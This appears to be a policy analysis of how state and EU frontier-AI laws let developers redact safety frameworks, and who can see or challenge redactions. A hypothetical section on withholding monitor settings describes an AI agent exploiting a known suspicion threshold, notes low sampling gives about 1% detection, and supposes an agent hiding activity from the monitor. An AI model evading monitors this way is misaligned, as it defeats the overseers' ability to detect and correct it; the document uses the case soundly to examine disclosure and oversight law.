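California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. AGORA, a database of AI laws, reproduces it as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law's main duties apply to "large frontier developers", companies that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and had revenue above $500 million the year before.

Under §22757.12(a), such a developer must publish a framework describing how it approaches ten subjects, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, the protection of unreleased models from theft, and the risk that a model used inside the company gets around oversight. When the developer releases a new model, §22757.12(c) requires it to publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results, and how much outside evaluators were involved.

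The developer may redact these documents under §22757.12(f), but only where a cut is "necessary" for one of five purposes:

- protecting its trade secrets
- protecting its cybersecurity
- protecting public safety
- protecting national security
- complying with federal or state law

A developer that redacts text must describe the "character and justification" of the redaction and keep the removed text for five years. However, it has to explain the redaction only as far as the reasons for secrecy allow, so it could claim that even the explanation would be dangerous.

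The law's list of reasons for withholding information does not include embarrassment. On paper, this makes the law stricter than Anthropic's policy, whose list of reasons is open-ended. In practice, much of what a company hides from competitors may count as a trade secret, including good safeguards and embarrassing gaps in them.

The clause protects only the developer's own trade secrets. Martinez (2025) points out that developers often license proprietary information from other firms under non-disclosure agreements. A contract is not a "federal or state law", so if a supplier built part of a safeguard and its contract forbids disclosure, the developer may have to break either the contract or the law.

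Martinez also notes that the right to redact covers only published documents. Under §22757.12(d), the developer sends the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally. The right to redact doesn't cover this summary, but the developer writes it and can leave out whatever it likes, as long as the result isn't misleading.

The summaries go to the Office of Emergency Services, and §22757.13(f) exempts both them and reports of serious incidents from California's public records law. The legislature's stated reason was that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. From 2027 the office must produce a yearly report with anonymised, combined information about incidents. This report will probably have the same weakness as the national totals for laboratory accidents.

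Nothing in SB 53 requires the developer to send anyone the unredacted framework. The state's officials read the same version as everybody else.

### New York's RAISE Act

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, and it follows California's law more closely than the earlier version did. Its redaction rule, in §1421(5), has the same five grounds, duty to explain and five-year period as California's.

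California's and New York's laws differ in how much they require a developer to write. California requires a framework to describe how the developer "approaches" each subject, whereas §1421(1) of New York's act requires it to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each one. *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, treats the two frameworks as identical, and they do cover the same ten subjects. But New York can cite the words "in detail" against a vague framework, an argument California may not have.

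New York is creating a new office in its Department of Financial Services, and §1429 allows the office to consider requiring developers to submit their frameworks. Since the right to redact covers only published documents, the office could presumably demand the full text, which would fill the largest gap in the law. The office would then have to keep the text safe. The public-records exemption in §1422(6) doesn't mention frameworks, so the office might have to rely on the ordinary exemptions.

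That exemption also seems to contain a drafting error. It covers assessments of internal use made under §1421, but the duty to send summaries of them to the office is in §1422. California's law puts the equivalent duty in the same section as the framework, so New York's drafters may have copied the reference without updating it. A court would probably still apply the exemption to the summaries, as the drafters obviously intended, but a journalist who wanted them could argue that it doesn't apply.

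### Illinois and its auditors

Illinois passed SB 315 in July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls the law's requirement for a yearly outside audit a first, with no equivalent in California or New York. Section 10(d) of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets out the audit requirement, which starts on January 1, 2028, the same day that large developers must have a framework in place.

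The auditor must have access to technical expertise in the safety of these models. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer pays for the audit, but the payment can't depend on the result. The auditor may see everything reasonably necessary for the job, including the unredacted version of whatever the developer has published, but the developer may make the auditor work on its premises, restrict note-taking and copying, and impose a duty of confidentiality.

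The auditor then writes a signed report on whether the developer has substantially complied, any material failures, the quality of the developer's internal controls, and the kind of information the auditor reviewed. Within 30 days the developer must publish a high-level summary and a copy of the report "with appropriate redactions", so the developer decides, at least at first, what to redact.

Under §10(d)(4), the developer sends Illinois officials the redacted audit report, and if they ask for access, they get it "with redactions" too. Yet §15(f)(3) protects any *unredacted* audit report that officials possess from public-records requests. The drafters apparently expected officials to have one sometimes, but the act doesn't give them a clear way to get it.

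The auditor checks only whether the developer has met the requirements of §10, which include following its own framework. A developer that promised a weak safeguard and ran it as promised could therefore pass.

However, the rule on redactions is also part of §10, so an auditor who takes the job seriously should compare the published framework with the full one and ask whether each redaction was necessary. The act doesn't mention this task separately, and some auditors may treat it as a formality. Still, this is the only provision in the three state laws that gives an outsider both the full text and a reason to check the redactions.

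### Who may be an auditor in California

In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on outside assessment of AI systems, which CIO Dive describes as a framework for independent evaluation and audits. Together, the bills regulate the people who assess AI systems, but they don't require developers to hire any of them.

SB 813 creates a status called "independent verification organization" for auditors with proven expertise in AI risk. By January 1, 2028, California's Government Operations Agency must write the rules for obtaining and losing it. The text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) lists what the agency has to consider:

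- A verifier may charge the company it assesses a market rate, but not a fee that depends on the result (§8898.1(c)).
- It must not depend on that company for its operations or management, and must be free from the company's control when it reaches its conclusions (also §8898.1(c)).
- Conflicts of interest, misleading reports and lapses in cybersecurity all count when the agency decides whether to suspend a verifier (§8898.1(b)).

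Verifiers must report each year on their methods and funding, and §8898.3 lets them redact those reports on much the same grounds as developers. Under §8898.4(a)(3), no developer has to use a verifier. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls the scheme voluntary and flexible.

The companion bill applies to a wider group. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), California must set up a public registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029, and from that date only registered auditors may sell or carry out a "covered AI audit". They can't negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it, or audit a company in which they have an interest that would compromise their judgement. Licensed accountants who meet certain conditions are exempt from some of these rules, presumably because their profession already has similar ones.

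The rules for auditors became weaker as the bill moved through the legislature. An earlier version would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it, and from disclosing confidential information except in certain circumstances. The official summary of the final bill mentions neither ban. If the final bill contains no such duty of confidentiality, secrecy will depend mainly on the contract between auditor and company. METR's experience suggests that the company will usually write the first draft of that contract.

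SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that assesses the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. Voluntary tests of a model's dangerous abilities probably fall outside that definition, so evaluators who do only such tests may not need to register. SB 53 requires no audit, so California will soon have registered auditors but won't require large developers to let them see their frameworks. Illinois does require this access but has no auditor registry.

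### The European Union

The EU's AI Act gives the regulator much more information than it gives the public. Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. They must also keep technical documentation, including test results, and give it to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, when it asks. Article 91 lets the Commission demand further information, and Article 92 lets it evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to source code if necessary.

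The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can choose to sign, requires more disclosure for the most capable models. A signatory must give the AI Office its unredacted safety framework (Measure 1.4) and a report on each model, redacted only where national security law requires it (Measure 7.7). It must publish summaries of these documents only if doing so is necessary to assess or reduce the models' risks, and it may leave out anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information (Measure 10.2).

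Article 78 requires officials to keep the information they receive confidential, to protect trade secrets, source code, public security and the effectiveness of inspections. This applies to outside experts as well as the Commission's own staff. The article also requires authorities to request only information they strictly need. It covers the answers to the Commission's August 2026 request for information on security practices, so the public may never read them.

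European readers may therefore see less than Californian readers, but they can know that an official was entitled to the full text.

### Withholding a monitor's settings

Suppose a developer monitors the AI agents that its staff use. The monitor gives each transcript a suspicion score from 0 to 100. Staff read every transcript that scores above 70 and a random sample of one in 10,000 of the rest. The developer wants to withhold the threshold and the sampling rate.

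The developer has a good reason to hide the threshold, because an agent could exploit it, but knowing a random sampling rate would help an agent little. The developer's real reason for hiding the rate might be that it is so low. If an agent misbehaved in 100 transcripts that all scored below 70, staff would have only about a 1% chance of reading any of them.

A developer can most easily withhold both numbers by leaving them out of its framework. In California, it may be able to satisfy the requirement to describe its "approach" by saying only that it monitors its agents and reviews suspicious transcripts. It then has no redactions to explain and no redacted information to keep for five years. METR's redaction tests had the same gap. New York requires developers to describe their approach "in detail", which makes the numbers harder to omit, though nobody has yet settled how much detail is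 enough.

If the developer does write the numbers down and then cuts them, this is what each audience would receive:

| Law | Public | Regulator | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | The framework with a note explaining the cut | The same, plus a confidential summary of internal risks that need not include either number | The law requires no audit |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same as in California, but with more detail around the cut | The same as in California, unless the new office demands full frameworks | The law requires no audit |
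| Illinois, SB 315 | The framework with a note, and later a redacted audit report | A summary of internal risks and the redacted audit report | Both numbers, perhaps only on the developer's premises |
| EU, for developers that signed the code | At most a summary, without the numbers | The full framework, with both numbers | "Appropriate" but undefined access for outside evaluators |

A note in the published framework might read "monitoring parameters removed to protect cybersecurity". This would be true of the threshold but misleading about the sampling rate. A reader in California couldn't tell from the note that the developer had removed two numbers, or that the justification for removing one of them was weak.

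An Illinois auditor would see both numbers and could report that the second half of the redaction wasn't necessary. The developer would then redact the auditor's report before publishing it. It could still remove the number, but it would struggle to find a lawful reason to remove the auditor's criticism.

Suppose an agent works out the threshold and hides its activity from the monitor. If nobody is hurt, the three state laws treat this as a "critical safety incident" only if it happened outside a test designed to provoke it and showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe. The developer initially decides whether the incident qualifies. If it does, the developer has 15 days to tell California, and 72 hours to tell New York and Illinois, in a "short and plain statement". The statement wouldn't have to mention either number, and the public would eventually see the incident only as part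 of an anonymised report.

### Who can challenge a redaction?

In California and New York, the attorney general can sue a developer that fails to publish a "compliant document", but private citizens can't. Publishing a document with unnecessary cuts should count as such a failure. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, while New York and Illinois allow up to $3 million for repeat violations. A $1 million penalty is about 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company covered, which has revenue just above $500 million. Under Article 101 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for misleading answers to a request for information.

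The bigger problem for an attorney general is knowing when to sue, because an unjustified redaction hides the evidence that it was unjustified. Developers must keep the removed text for five years, but that helps only if somebody asks for it, and none of the three state laws sets out a procedure for asking. An attorney general could presumably demand the text during an investigation or a lawsuit. California's case against OpenAI, which followed the Hugging Face attack, might bring withheld documents before a judge, whether or not redactions become an issue. The laws also don't require developers to publish a digital fingerprint of the full text, which a court could use to check that the text it receives matches the original.

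Employees are the most likely source of a tip. Section 1107.1 of California's Labor Code, added by SB 53, protects staff who tell the attorney general that their company has broken the law, and Illinois has a similar rule. Both cover only employees responsible for dealing with the risk of serious incidents. That probably includes an engineer on the monitoring team, but it might not include the communications employee who drafted the misleading note. The RAISE Act has no employee protections of its own, although New York's general employment law may help. None of these provisions clearly protects an outside auditor in Illinois who thinks the developer has cut too much from his report.

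*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, compared seven American systems for enforcing security standards, including ones for nuclear power, chemicals and health care. It found that such a system needs a capable body in charge, clear requirements, a way to verify compliance, and enforcement. Security gaps were more frequent in systems where one of these was weak. By this standard, California and New York have requirements and penalties for AI developers but hardly any verification.

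Nuclear plants keep their security arrangements secret from the public but not from their regulator. They submit unredacted security plans to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which limits access to people who need to know, inspects the plants and stages mock attacks on them. Chemical plants gave their plans to the Department of Homeland Security on similar terms until Congress let that programme lapse in 2023.

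Mitch and colleagues sketch a comparable system for AI, in which developers would submit security plans for approval and the government would inspect them and try to break in. They rate it the most secure of their four options and the most burdensome for companies. A state office that held every developer's monitoring settings would also be an attractive target for spies, as Clipper's database of keys would have been, and a small office might not protect the settings well.

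An office could avoid most of that risk by reading the full text at the company without keeping a copy, as Illinois auditors may have to do. No outsider in California or New York has a right under these laws to compare a developer's redacted framework with the original until New York's office demands full frameworks or somebody uses a subpoena. Illinois auditors will be able to make that comparison from 2028, but if the developer redacts the audit report, nobody has to check those redactions before the public reads it.
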